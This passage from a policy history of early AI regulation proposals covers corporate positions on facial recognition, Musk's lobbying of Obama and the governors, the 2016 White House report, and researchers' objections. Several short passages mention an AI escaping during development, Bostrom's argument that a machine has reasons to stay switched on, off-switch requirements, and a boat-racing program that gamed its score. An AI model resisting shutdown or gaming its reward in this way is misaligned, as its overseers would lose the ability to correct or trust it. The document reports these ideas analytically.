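That same month, Amazon was undecided about Washington State's bill and asked for changes to its rule on third-party testing (ETCentric's *Microsoft Advocates For Washington State AI Regulation Bill* (2019)). In June, Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, welcomed federal legislation in general terms (Hellmann's *Amazon speaks out in favor of regulating facial-recognition technology* (2019)). In September, Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, told reporters that his staff were writing regulations to propose to legislators, but that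 "you don't want to put the brakes on it" (RetailWire's *Amazon wants to take the lead on regulating facial recognition tech* (2019)). Privacy advocates worried that drafts like these would weaken stricter state and city rules (MuckRock's *As facial recognition begins to face regulatory scrutiny*). Congress did not pass a law regulating facial recognition in these years.

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, wrote in *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI* (Financial Times, January 2020) that there was "no question in my mind" that AI needed regulation. His examples of harm were deepfakes (realistic fabricated videos) and abusive uses of facial recognition. He wanted governments to weigh the harms against the benefits and to align their rules with each other. He thought existing regulation was a good starting point for medical devices, but that self-driving cars would need new rules.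 He did not propose a new agency or any limit on what companies could build, even though Google owned DeepMind, the laboratory that Altman and Musk had set out to beat.

Pichai's timing made people suspicious because he was in Brussels that week, fifteen months before the European Commission proposed its AI Act. TNW's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020) described his article as an attempt to pre-empt strict rules, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) wrote that executives were embracing regulation as long as they could write it on their own terms. Unlike Microsoft and Amazon, however, Google had declined to sell a general facial recognition service until there were proper safeguards.

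IBM's proposal came out the same week, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Hagemann and Leclerc, who ran IBM's new policy institute, argued for strict rules on risky uses of AI and light ones elsewhere. Companies would disclose when they were using AI, be able to explain its decisions, and test it for bias before and after deployment. Their duties would depend on whether they supplied the system or operated it. If a bank bought a program to screen loan applications, for example, the seller might have to document how it trained the program, and the bank would have to check the results on its own customers.

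IBM also wanted most of its rules to apply when AI was deployed, which conflicted with what Altman and Musk wanted. It endorsed a principle from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, that governments should help AI move quickly from research to deployment, and it treated the two stages as carrying different responsibilities. Altman's air-gapped computers and human approval of each improvement were meant for the stage before deployment. A superhuman system that escaped during development would not have broken IBM's rules on bias or disclosure, because nobody would yet have put it to use.

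IBM, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were mostly addressing harms that already existed. Facial recognition programs made more mistakes with women and people with darker skin, and police were already using them. Smith still argued for acting early, saying at Davos that the world "should not wait for the technology to mature" (CIO Dive). The bias tests the companies proposed also had a practical advantage over anything Altman or Musk had asked for, because inspectors already knew how to run them.

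### Where Bill Gates stood

Gates's own words don't support the claim that he wanted AI regulated, though journalists often listed him beside Musk as someone who did. The think-tank note *AI Regulation and the Administration* (American Action Forum, 2020) also listed him this way.

In a Reddit question session on 28 January 2015, Gates wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence" and agreed with Musk (Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015)). He expected machines to do many jobs without being superintelligent at first, and to become a concern a few decades later. But in an interview quoted in the forum post *Bill Gates*, he said he was "certainly not in the camp that believes we ought to stop things" or slow them down. He wanted people to study the problem.

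A Reddit user asked Gates about regulation in March 2016. He answered that he had not seen "any concrete proposal on how you would do the regulation", but he thought the idea worth discussing because a few people who controlled an extremely intelligent system would have dangerous power (Hutt, 2016, *Bill Gates on Reddit*). Altman had published his five proposals a year earlier. Gates may not have read them, or may have agreed with Altman that they were not nearly specific enough.

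Gates later became a little less concerned about timing. In September 2017 he said the control problem that worried Musk was not imminent and that people shouldn't panic (VentureBeat, 2017). But he did not dismiss the danger as Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had that July, and said nobody should "blithely ignore" it. In 2023 he opposed the six-month pause that Musk supported, as Bove reported in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research* (2023).

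| Who asked, and when | Object | Instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 company founders, August 2017 | Lethal autonomous weapons | Action by the states in a UN weapons treaty; a ban on use, in the press release | No binding rules by November 2026 |
| Microsoft, July 2018 | Facial recognition | Expert commission set up by Congress | No commission |
| Microsoft, December 2018 | Facial recognition | Laws on testing, notice, human review and police surveillance | Washington State law of 2020, for government agencies only |
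| Amazon, February to September 2019 | Facial recognition | Federal law, with guidelines for police | No federal law |
| Google, January 2020 | Harmful uses of AI in general | Proportionate rules, aligned between countries | No law that anyone can trace to the request |
| IBM, January 2020 | Risky uses of AI, especially biased decisions | Disclosure, explanation and bias testing, with duties split between supplier and operator | No law that anyone can trace to the request |
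| Bill Gates, 2015 to 2017 | Superintelligence | None; he favoured study and discussion | Not applicable |

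## How did the White House and the governors respond?

By his own account, Musk urged President Barack Obama in person to regulate AI in 2015, two years before he made the case to the governors. *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'* (Mollman, 2023) reports an April 2023 tweet in which Musk wrote that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama as president to encourage AI regulation, and had not promoted Tesla or SpaceX. Musk gave a fuller account to his biographer, Walter Isaacson. According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), Musk explained the risk to the president and suggested regulation. "Obama got it," Musk told Isaacson, but Musk concluded that the president would not think the matter important enough to act on.

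### When they met, and what they discussed

The accounts differ on the date. Mollman, writing about Musk's tweet, mentioned that Obama had dinner with Musk in San Francisco in February 2015. According to Business Insider's *Here's where President Obama dined with Elon Musk and Marc Benioff*, about a dozen well-known technology figures ate with the president at a restaurant that evening, so the dinner was not a private meeting.

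Isaacson dates the one-on-one meeting to May 2015, and he is probably right. The Obama Presidential Library's *Photographs and Video of Elon Musk (22-16594-F)*, released after a freedom of information request, includes photographs of Musk's visit to the White House on 21 May 2015. The only other White House event it lists for that year is a dinner with scientific leaders in March. The pictures don't show what the two men talked about.

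If the May date is right, Musk saw Obama four days before Altman emailed Musk to propose an AI laboratory. Isaacson writes that Musk turned to Altman after deciding that Obama would not act. The order of events fits this account, but Altman made the proposal, and the two had been working on their letter to the government since March. The meeting might also help explain why Musk agreed so readily in June to put the letter aside. If he thought the president had already heard the request and would do nothing, a letter asking Washington for regulation would have seemed less urgent. However, this explanation does not appear in any email that has come to light.

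Musk repeated his account of the meeting under oath in April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. "I really just wanted to warn him about AI," he testified. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, wanted to persuade the jury that Musk's safety concerns grew whenever somebody else was in charge. He asked whether anyone but Musk had "ever made the claim" that the meeting was about AI safety. Axios reported the exchange in *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*.

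Musk had told the story of his meeting with Obama on Joe Rogan's podcast in September 2018, more than five years before he first sued, so he did not invent it for the trial. Sportskeeda's *Joe Rogan shares "2050 documentary" clip of Elon Musk warning governors* quotes him as saying that he met Obama "just for one reason" and that the president "certainly listened". TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018) mentioned the claim within days of the broadcast.

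Obama has also come close to confirming part of it. In an interview published in October 2016, he said that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" who were concerned about superintelligent machines. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the remark. "All of us" could include Obama's staff, and he named no meeting, so the remark would not quite have answered Savitt. But it does make it likely that Obama had heard about the danger from Musk himself.

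It is less clear whether Musk asked the president for regulation. His accounts differ, as he mentioned a warning in court, regulation to Isaacson and on Twitter, and a government committee to Rogan. His memory of such events is inexact, since he also told Rogan, incorrectly, that he had addressed all 50 governors. The best evidence that he did ask is circumstantial. In May 2015 he was helping Altman gather signatures for a letter asking the US government to regulate AI, so it would have been odd not to raise the subject when alone with the president.

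### Obama's light touch

Obama explained his own view when he guest-edited the November 2016 issue of *Wired*. He discussed AI at the White House with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, and the magazine published the conversation online on 12 October, according to MIT News. ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI* includes long extracts.

Obama thought the government should begin with "a relatively light touch", investing heavily in research, and get "a little bit more" involved as a technology matured and had to fit into existing regulation. This left room for AI rules, but later than Musk wanted them, because Obama expected officials to do a better job once they could see what they were regulating.

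Obama told his national security team not to worry "as much yet about machines taking over the world" and to worry instead about hostile governments and other groups breaking into computer systems. He considered this much like the cybersecurity work they already did. Altman had also described that danger in his blog post, using attacks on financial markets and air traffic control as examples, but he wanted new rules to cover it.

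Obama saw "some prudence" in benchmarks that would show general intelligence on the horizon. He said that if people could see it coming over three or five decades, their children or grandchildren could work out what to do. He added that general intelligence might never come.

The two sides disagreed mainly about how much warning there would be. Obama's plan would work well with 30 years' notice but not with two, since the FAA took almost four and a half years to write its detailed rule after the Buffalo crash. Altman had written that progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical". In that case, a benchmark helps only if officials have already decided what to do when an AI passes it, and Obama did not say what they would do.

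Obama was bolder about money. He said the space programme had once taken half a per cent of national income, which he put at $80 billion a year in current dollars, while the government was probably spending less than $1 billion on AI. His $80 billion is close to the $100 billion Altman had suggested on stage in 2015. But Altman's figure was for research on AI safety, whereas Obama was talking about AI research in general, most of which would have made AI more capable.

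### The White House report of October 2016

On the day the interview came out, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. The council's staff had held five public workshops that year and received 161 written comments. Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote in the cover letter that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years.

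The council devoted a few paragraphs to the fear of superintelligence and attributed some of the recent attention to "influential industry leaders". It concluded that these long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy" because the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to address the security, privacy and safety problems that AI was already causing and to fund research on longer-term ones.

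This is a good argument for research and monitoring, which cost little and are useful either way. It fails for a policy as expensive as the pause Musk would later propose to the governors, because the value of such a policy depends on how likely the fears are to be justified. Suppose, using invented figures, that holding back every AI developer for a year would cost $100 billion and would prevent a loss of $10 trillion if the fears were justified. The pause would then be worthwhile only if the chance that they are justified is above 1 per cent.

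The council could have argued that a pause in 2016 would have prevented nothing, because no system was close to being dangerous. That is a stronger argument, but it depends on the forecast. The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. But it also cited a survey, co-written by Nick Bostrom, in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. Spreading a 50 per cent chance evenly over the 24 years from 2016 gives about 42 per cent by 2036, which is far from "very unlikely".

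The council thought such predictions highly uncertain, noting that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely been better than coin flips and that people had a long history of being too optimistic about AI. But the poor record of long-range forecasts is equally a reason to doubt a confident prediction that something will not happen for 20 years.

### Who was asking for rules in 2016?

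The council reported that commenters generally agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice "would be inadvisable at this time". They thought the government could adapt existing rules, for instance by extending car safety standards to self-driving cars.

Those who worried most about superintelligence did not push hard for regulation. Among the submissions that MIRI reproduced, MIRI researcher Andrew Critch asked for more training in how systems fail, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford listed four research topics that it considered ready for funding. Ian Goodfellow, writing for OpenAI, suggested that public money could help researchers deal with the problem early "rather than trying to react to serious problems after they occur". He applied this argument for proactive action to research grants and did not ask for rules. OpenAI was then about six months old, and both of its co-chairs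 had publicly called for regulation.

Ryan Hagemann, who later co-wrote IBM's proposal for precision regulation, used OpenAI as an argument for leaving companies alone. In a comment to the White House while he was at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, he said that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction novels and school debating clubs. He cited OpenAI as evidence that technology entrepreneurs were already thinking ahead about the implications of advanced AI. Altman, by contrast, had thought it would be useful to call for regulation after founding the laboratory.

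Stephen Smith of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, came closest to proposing a new restriction. He thought most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but he pointed out that automated systems, such as those used in high-speed share trading, can act faster and on a larger scale than people can monitor. He suggested that the government consider whether to limit speed and scale in some settings. Such a limit would have applied to how AI is used, though it resembles Altman's idea of slowing a self-improving program by requiring a person to approve each step.

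Even MIRI, which worked on the dangers of superintelligence, called the report "very promising" because the council had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities, although this was much less than Altman had asked for.

The council accepted proactive regulation where an agency already had the power to impose it. It praised the FAA's new rule on small drones, which had taken effect that August. The rule covered drones under 55 pounds and allowed them to fly only in daylight, no higher than 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and not over people. The FAA planned to relax these limits as experience showed how to do so safely, which is roughly the approach Musk wanted for AI. But Congress had long ago given the FAA authority over the nation's airspace, and no agency had similar authority over the training of AI systems.

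### Tracking the milestones

Three of the council's recommendations were about monitoring AI. The council said that a subcommittee on machine learning and AI, which the administration had set up that May, should follow developments and report regularly to senior officials, especially on "milestones" that might foreshadow a leap in ability. It also said that the government should follow other countries' progress towards the same milestones, and that companies should keep the government updated on their general progress, "including the likelihood of milestones being reached soon".

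The council had asked researchers what such milestones might look like, and they gave three kinds of answer. Some would watch for a single system that could do broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot as capable as a person at the full range of housework. Others would watch for a single method that could do jobs that had previously needed several. The most common technical suggestion was transfer learning, in which a program applies what it has learned to new tasks. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

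The next few years showed how hard it is to choose a good signal. By the end of 2022, ChatGPT could translate between many languages and write verse in Russian, but no robot could keep house as well as a person, so an official waiting for such a robot would have missed the more important change.

These recommendations are quite close to Altman's first proposal, that regulators should observe the progress of AI, and to the "insight" Musk asked for. They are much weaker on compulsion and on what should happen next.

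| | Altman, March 2015 | Musk, July and August 2017 | White House, October 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would watch | A new agency | A new regulatory agency | An existing subcommittee of officials from across the government |
| What companies would provide | Periodic demonstrations of their systems, but not their methods | Not specified | Updates on general progress and on milestones likely to come soon |
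| Duty on companies | Compulsory | Not specified | Voluntary |
| Hidden projects | Search for them worldwide | Not mentioned | Monitor other countries |
| What would follow | Safeguards past "a certain checkpoint" | Rules, once the government understood AI | A report to senior officials |

The difference in the first row would have mattered to Altman, who wanted a new agency because he thought the government had lost the technology industry's trust. The council's subcommittee had members from 20 departments and agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA). Google, whose data links the NSA had secretly tapped, would have been voluntarily reporting its progress to a group that included the NSA.

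Voluntary reporting was also likely to work worst when it was most needed. The council observed that in 2016 most basic AI research came from academics and from commercial laboratories that published regularly, but warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made the laboratories more secretive. In January 2016, Sutskever had already told his colleagues that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AGI.

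Still, the monitoring needed no new law and would have been a first step if officials had kept it up. If the subcommittee had published a list of milestones each year, along with the ones companies expected to reach soon, the governors in Providence would have had more than Musk's word to rely on.

### The governors' meeting

The governors Musk addressed in July 2017 were not inclined to discuss restrictions. Brian Sandoval of Nevada, who had invited him, was about to begin a year as chair of the National Governors Association. Under the theme "Ahead of the Curve", he encouraged his colleagues to become "innovation governors" on renewable energy and transport. His predecessor used a drone to pass him the chairman's gavel. Sandoval introduced Musk as the "personification of technological innovation", and in 2014 his state had given Tesla $1.3 billion in incentives to build a battery factory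 there. These details come from Rindels, *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*.

Doug Ducey of Arizona objected most directly. He said that, as someone who had been cutting regulation, he was surprised Musk wanted to bring in "regulations before we know exactly what we're dealing with". The full remark is in KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a story from National Public Radio (NPR).

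Musk more or less agreed with Ducey, replying that the government's first job was to understand the field and that rules should come afterwards. This resolves Ducey's objection if the new agency only gathers information, since he also thought learning about AI should come first. The objection still applies to the pause Musk had called for a few minutes earlier, which would stop companies while regulators were still deciding what to do.

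Ducey was already trying his preferred approach in Arizona. In 2015 he had signed an order welcoming tests of self-driving cars, and at the end of 2016 he welcomed Uber's test cars after California stopped them for lack of a permit. On 18 March 2018, eight months after the meeting in Providence, one of those cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days later. This was quick for reactive regulation, and it was possible because everybody could see what had happened and the governor had the power to stop the tests. But a permit system with stricter conditions might have saved Herzberg's life.

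### Hickenlooper's interest

John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, was much more impressed. He told NPR three days later that "you could have heard a pin drop" while Musk spoke, and that he had spent more time thinking about Musk's warning than about anything else he heard that weekend.

He had understood Musk to be talking about something more familiar than superintelligence. He described to NPR a powerful AI used as a weapon to shut down parts of a city by cutting off its electricity or water. Governors have to deal with the results of such attacks, which is probably why this threat stayed with him. It is also closer to what Obama had told his security team to worry about than to the runaway machine in Altman's blog posts.

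Hickenlooper also gave a reason for acting early that Musk had not used. He said that by the time a government regulates something, "everyone's got a self-interest", and a rule means taking something away from people who already have it. This argument would apply even if AI did not threaten civilisation, and it would apply equally to a new kind of loan or pesticide.

Ducey and Hickenlooper each raised one half of a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but does not know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, too many people and businesses depend on the technology for change to be easy. Ducey's objection concerns the early stage and Hickenlooper's the later one, and both are correct. Musk's plan for insight and then oversight is a reasonable attempt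 to get round the problem, since an agency that starts early can learn while rules are still easy to impose. Its weakness is that companies build up interests while the agency is learning.

Hickenlooper suggested that a bipartisan group of governors work on possible solutions, as some were then doing on health care. At the end of August 2017, Hickenlooper and John Kasich, the Republican governor of Ohio, sent Congress a plan to steady the insurance market, which six other governors had also signed. But neither Hickenlooper nor the association appears to have followed up Musk's speech with a similar proposal for overseeing AI developers, and Sandoval's initiative concentrated on energy and transport, as he had intended.

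Governors would have found it hard to act on Musk's request. The agencies he named as models were federal, and only Congress could create a new one. Most of the leading American laboratories were in California, so a law in Colorado or Arizona could have controlled what companies sold there but not the models they trained in California. The governors could have lobbied Congress together, but Musk did not ask them to.

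Hickenlooper returned to the subject only after he became a US senator. In July 2024, he and Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican from West Virginia, introduced a bill that would have required the government's standards agency to write voluntary guidelines for third-party audits of AI systems. That Congress ended without passing the bill.

### What Musk asked for in private

Musk also discussed car sales in private meetings with at least three governors that day. Several states have franchise laws that require manufacturers to sell through independent dealers, which prevents Tesla from selling directly to customers. According to the Associated Press, Tesla asked for the meeting with John Bel Edwards of Louisiana, who had recently signed a law that the company considered a ban on its sales there. Edwards said they spoke briefly and that he invited Musk to come to Louisiana and work out a compromise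 with the state's car dealers. Representatives of Rhode Island's Gina Raimondo, who hosted the conference, and Connecticut's Dannel Malloy confirmed that direct sales also came up in their meetings.

Musk could consistently oppose one regulation and support another. Franchise laws protect car dealers from competition, and he could fairly say that they have little to do with safety. They are a good example of the regulatory capture he complained about to Lex Fridman two years later.

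Musk pursued his request on cars more directly than his request on AI. On cars, he sought out individual governors who had the power to change a specific law. On AI, he gave a speech to a whole room, and two of the governors had to press him before he said what he wanted them to do. He had claimed to have set his companies' business aside to talk to Obama about AI. In Providence he raised both subjects, and only the request on cars was specific enough for a governor to act on.

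### The Trump administration

Musk had also given up his regular access to the White House by the time he addressed the governors. He had joined President Donald Trump's business advisory councils but left them in June 2017, when Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the Paris climate agreement. Rindels reports that Musk, when asked about this in Providence, said he had used every meeting to argue for sustainability and "other issues". He gave immigration as his example and did not mention AI.

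In March 2017, Mike Allen of Axios asked Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin about AI taking American jobs. Mnuchin said the problem was 50 to 100 years away and not on his radar screen. Writers often quote this remark to illustrate the Trump administration's early attitude to AI, but he was talking about employment, not responding to Musk, who did not speak to the governors until four months later.

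Mnuchin's answer on jobs contradicted the previous administration. Five months earlier, the Obama White House had written that AI's main short-term economic effect would be to automate tasks, and that this would probably hit lower-paid workers hardest. The same answer about superintelligence would have been fairly ordinary, since the council's report gave expert estimates for the arrival of AGI ranging from 2030 to centuries away.

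At a White House meeting on AI with executives from more than 30 companies on 10 May 2018, Michael Kratsios, Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy, promised that the government would remove barriers to innovation wherever it could. He said the administration was not in the business of conquering "imaginary beasts", and that nobody had regulated flight before the Wright brothers took off or cut the telephone lines before Alexander Graham Bell made his first call. Kratsios had been chief of staff at the investment firm of Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal with Musk. Fortune (2017) had described Musk's speech to the governors as surprising because some people thought he shared the anti-regulation outlook that Thiel exemplified.

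Kratsios and Musk both cited aviation but drew opposite conclusions. Musk had asked the governors whether anyone would want to abolish the FAA, and Kratsios pointed out that aviation began without it. Both were right about the history. But the examples of the telephone and the aeroplane apply to AI only if its early mistakes are small enough to survive and learn from, and Musk's whole case was that AI would be different. Calling the danger imaginary assumes that AI's mistakes will be small too, and Kratsios gave no reason to think so.

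The history of aviation also supports his argument less than he suggested. Congress passed the first federal law on the safety of civil flying, the Air Commerce Act, in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. By then there had been many fatal crashes, and aviation industry leaders were among those pressing for the law. They believed the public would not buy tickets until the government licensed pilots and inspected aircraft.

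## What objections did researchers and other executives raise?

Most of the AI researchers whom journalists asked about Musk's speech to the governors thought he was exaggerating the danger. They disagreed about regulation, and one wanted it sooner than Musk did. The statements in this table come from Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, published within days of the speech.

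| Who | On Musk's warning | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence | A distraction from jobs and weapons | Public education, and research on AI that monitors other AI; no new agency |
| Toby Walsh, University of New South Wales | Alarmist, because most experts expected human-level machines to take at least 50 more years | Immediate rules on "stupid AI", such as biased algorithms and killer robots |
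| Martin Ford, author of a book on automation | Legitimate, but about something probably 30 to 50 years away or more | No limits on AI development; attention to jobs, privacy and cyberwarfare |
| Raja Chatila, chair of an engineers' initiative on AI ethics | Less urgent than the harm from putting growth ahead of society | Transparency and accountability from everyone who builds AI |

Walsh's and Musk's views were closer than the word "alarmist" suggests. Five weeks later, Musk signed the founders' letter on autonomous weapons that Walsh had helped organise.

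### A distant danger and present harms

In Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk*, Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complained that Musk dwelt on "rather far-fetched" takeovers by superintelligent machines and that his "megaphone" was distorting the public debate. He said the 2016 White House report had left out such worries because they were not a valid concern. In fact, the report discussed them and concluded that they should have little effect on current policy. Kambhampati accepted that a small number of people should think about them.

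François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, tweeted that AI made "a few existing threats worse" and that it was unclear whether it created any new ones. Musk had told the governors that he had seen the most advanced AI. Chollet's colleague David Ha replied that he had seen it too and was "not impressed at all", according to Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk's Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*. This was a fair reply, since Musk's argument relied on what he had seen and nobody else could check what either man had seen.

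Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, said that spring that researchers were still decades from matching human intelligence (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). He also doubted that a powerful AI would be dangerous in the way Musk imagined. In Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, the interviewer described a hedge fund's program that buys up food and destroys the rest of the world's supply. LeCun replied that most companies maximise profits too, and that laws already keep them from wrecking the economy. This is probably the best answer anyone gave to Musk's story about the share portfolio. But the law can restrain such a program only if the authorities can catch and stop it, and Altman's superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) would by definition be cleverer than they are.

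LeCun (2019) added an argument from biology in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, saying that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct and no impulse to dominate. Bostrom's argument does not depend on a survival instinct, however, because almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. A machine can also behave badly without malice. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, describes an OpenAI program that learned to win points in a boat-racing game by spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming other boats, though nobody had told it to ram them.

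Walsh made the most reasonable case for waiting. He argued that if human-level machines were 50 years off, researchers would have worked out the safeguards by then, and officials could spend their limited time on current harms. But he was relying on what a majority of experts expected. If 60 of 100 experts put human-level AI after 2067, the other 40 expect it sooner, and a government deciding whether to take precautions should give their forecasts a lot of weight.

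The Future of Life Institute, to which Musk had given $10 million in 2015, replied roughly along these lines. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017) cited the Asilomar Principles, which more than 1,200 AI researchers had signed. Under one principle, people must plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact, so even an unlikely disaster may deserve some effort if it is bad enough. Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark also thought officials should deal with job losses, self-driving cars and automated decisions at the same time.

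The claim that Musk was a distraction is partly testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested it on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The doomsday items raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which worried people more than catastrophe did throughout. In one experiment there was a hint of distraction, as readers of the doomsday items rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the effect did not appear in a larger experiment three weeks later.

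*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly treats the effect on regulators' attention and research funding as an open question, since reading five headlines is very different from running a legislature. But there is little sign of distraction in the years before ChatGPT. Washington State passed a law on facial recognition in 2020, while none of the governors who heard Musk appears to have proposed an agency for AI developers.

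### Which forecasts failed

LeCun's record might have made people cautious about his judgment even in 2017. In January 2016, two weeks before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, he said such a machine was unlikely to exist.

Other confident statements have aged badly. Discover wrote in July 2017 that an AI that excelled at chess would fail "miserably" if asked to describe a chair, and took this as a sign that general intelligence was far away. Five years later, ChatGPT could describe a chair. LeCun said in October 2019 that until there was "a hint of a beginning of a design" for autonomous AI with real intelligence, people were "arguing about the sex of angels" (The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019)). Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, more than two years earlier.

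The critics were also wrong about who was worried. Etzioni said at a conference in March 2018 that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists this was "very much a fringe argument". But Metz's article quotes two researchers who had some concerns. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that researchers could not understand the impact of the systems they were building. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wanted to "use the downtime" to prepare, though he thought Musk's views extreme. In May 2023 leading AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

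The forecasts with dates are harder to judge, because human-level AI would have to arrive before 2047 to prove Ford wrong and before 2067 to prove Walsh wrong. Both forecasts already look much too slow, now that one program can translate, write software and hold a conversation. The scepticism of Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer who co-founded iRobot, has held up better for machines that have to move about in the physical world. In FlowingData's *iRobot founder with a practical view of AI and robotics* (2025), he points out that people who saw driverless cars in 2007 expected them everywhere right away, and that almost 20 years later they still ran only in small areas. By then they were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, so they had been delayed but had not failed. Brooks still thinks AGI "could be 300 years away" (merimerimeri's *Best thing I read this week* (2025)).

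Experts still disagree about existential risk from AI. One respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) said that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all", while another thought the biggest risk was people ruling out catastrophe.

### What would the rules apply to?

On the Monday after Musk's speech, Brooks told an audience at MIT, "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas." Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* also quotes his complaint that people like Musk "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought it odd for Musk to warn of deadly AI after somebody had "died in a car he built that was self-driving" (Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems*).

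Brooks's challenge concerned hypocrisy, but also the difficulty of deciding what to regulate. A regulator can test a car's software on a road, but nobody could say what an inspector of "AI" would inspect. Oren Etzioni and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, made the argument more generally in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published that summer in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They agreed with a Stanford study panel that regulating AI in general would be misguided, because AI "isn't any one thing" and the risks differ from field to field. Ducey had raised a version of this objection in Providence.

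In July, Etzioni told Discover that AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Six weeks later he proposed some. Etzioni (2017), in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a *New York Times* article of 1 September, offered three rules modelled on Asimov's laws of robotics. The full text is in The Community Voice's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a reprint:

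1. An AI system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator. Etzioni wanted courts to reject the excuse "My A.I. did it", even if the owner could not have understood or anticipated what the system did.
2. An AI system must clearly disclose that it is not human. His example was Jill Watson, a program that had worked as a teaching assistant on an online course at Georgia Tech in 2016 without the students realising.
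3. An AI system may not keep or disclose confidential information without explicit approval from the source of that information. He was thinking of smart speakers, talking dolls and robot vacuum cleaners that map people's homes.

Oren Etzioni called his three rules for AI "sound but far from complete". Bill Hibbard, who had written about AI safety for years, saw a difficulty with the third, which barred AI systems from keeping or disclosing confidential information without the source's approval. He raised it in a letter that the *New York Times* did not print. Hibbard (2017), in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, argued that to benefit from AI, people would need it to know all about them and about everyone they dealt with.

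The liability rule is the strongest of the three because it needs no new agency and gives the owner a reason to be careful, but it is mostly reactive. If Musk's hypothetical trading program started a war, Etzioni's rule would let a court punish the hedge fund only afterwards, if courts were still functioning. Etzioni seems to have noticed this gap, since he added that AI should not be weaponised and that any AI must have an "impregnable" off switch. The off-switch requirement regulates the development of every AI system, so it still needs a definition of AI, and nobody knew how to guarantee such a switch in a very capable machine.

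A scholar at the Hastings Center and Yale replied to the Etzionis that autumn in Issues in Science and Technology's *Eyes on AI*. The scholar agreed that fear of extinction did not justify regulating all AI development, but thought somebody still had to monitor discoveries and decide which systems were fit to use. Aguirre and colleagues made a similar point about Musk, whose actual proposal they thought the press had overlooked. He had called for an agency that would begin by finding out what was going on. That proposal is a good answer to the objection that nobody yet knows what to regulate, but it doesn't justify the pause Musk had also asked for.

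In December 2023, after a long federal investigation of crashes, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen its software's checks that drivers were paying attention. In Europe, a carmaker needs approval before it sells such software, and Teslarati reports that a Swedish transport authority has resisted approving Tesla's Full Self-Driving system over speeding. The Etzionis raised the same concern in 2017. The Tesla in the fatal 2016 Florida crash was travelling nine miles an hour over the limit, and they wanted a second AI system to keep driverless cars from speeding. Europe's approval rule is proactive and applies to a specific use of AI, so Musk's critics did not have to choose between the two approaches.

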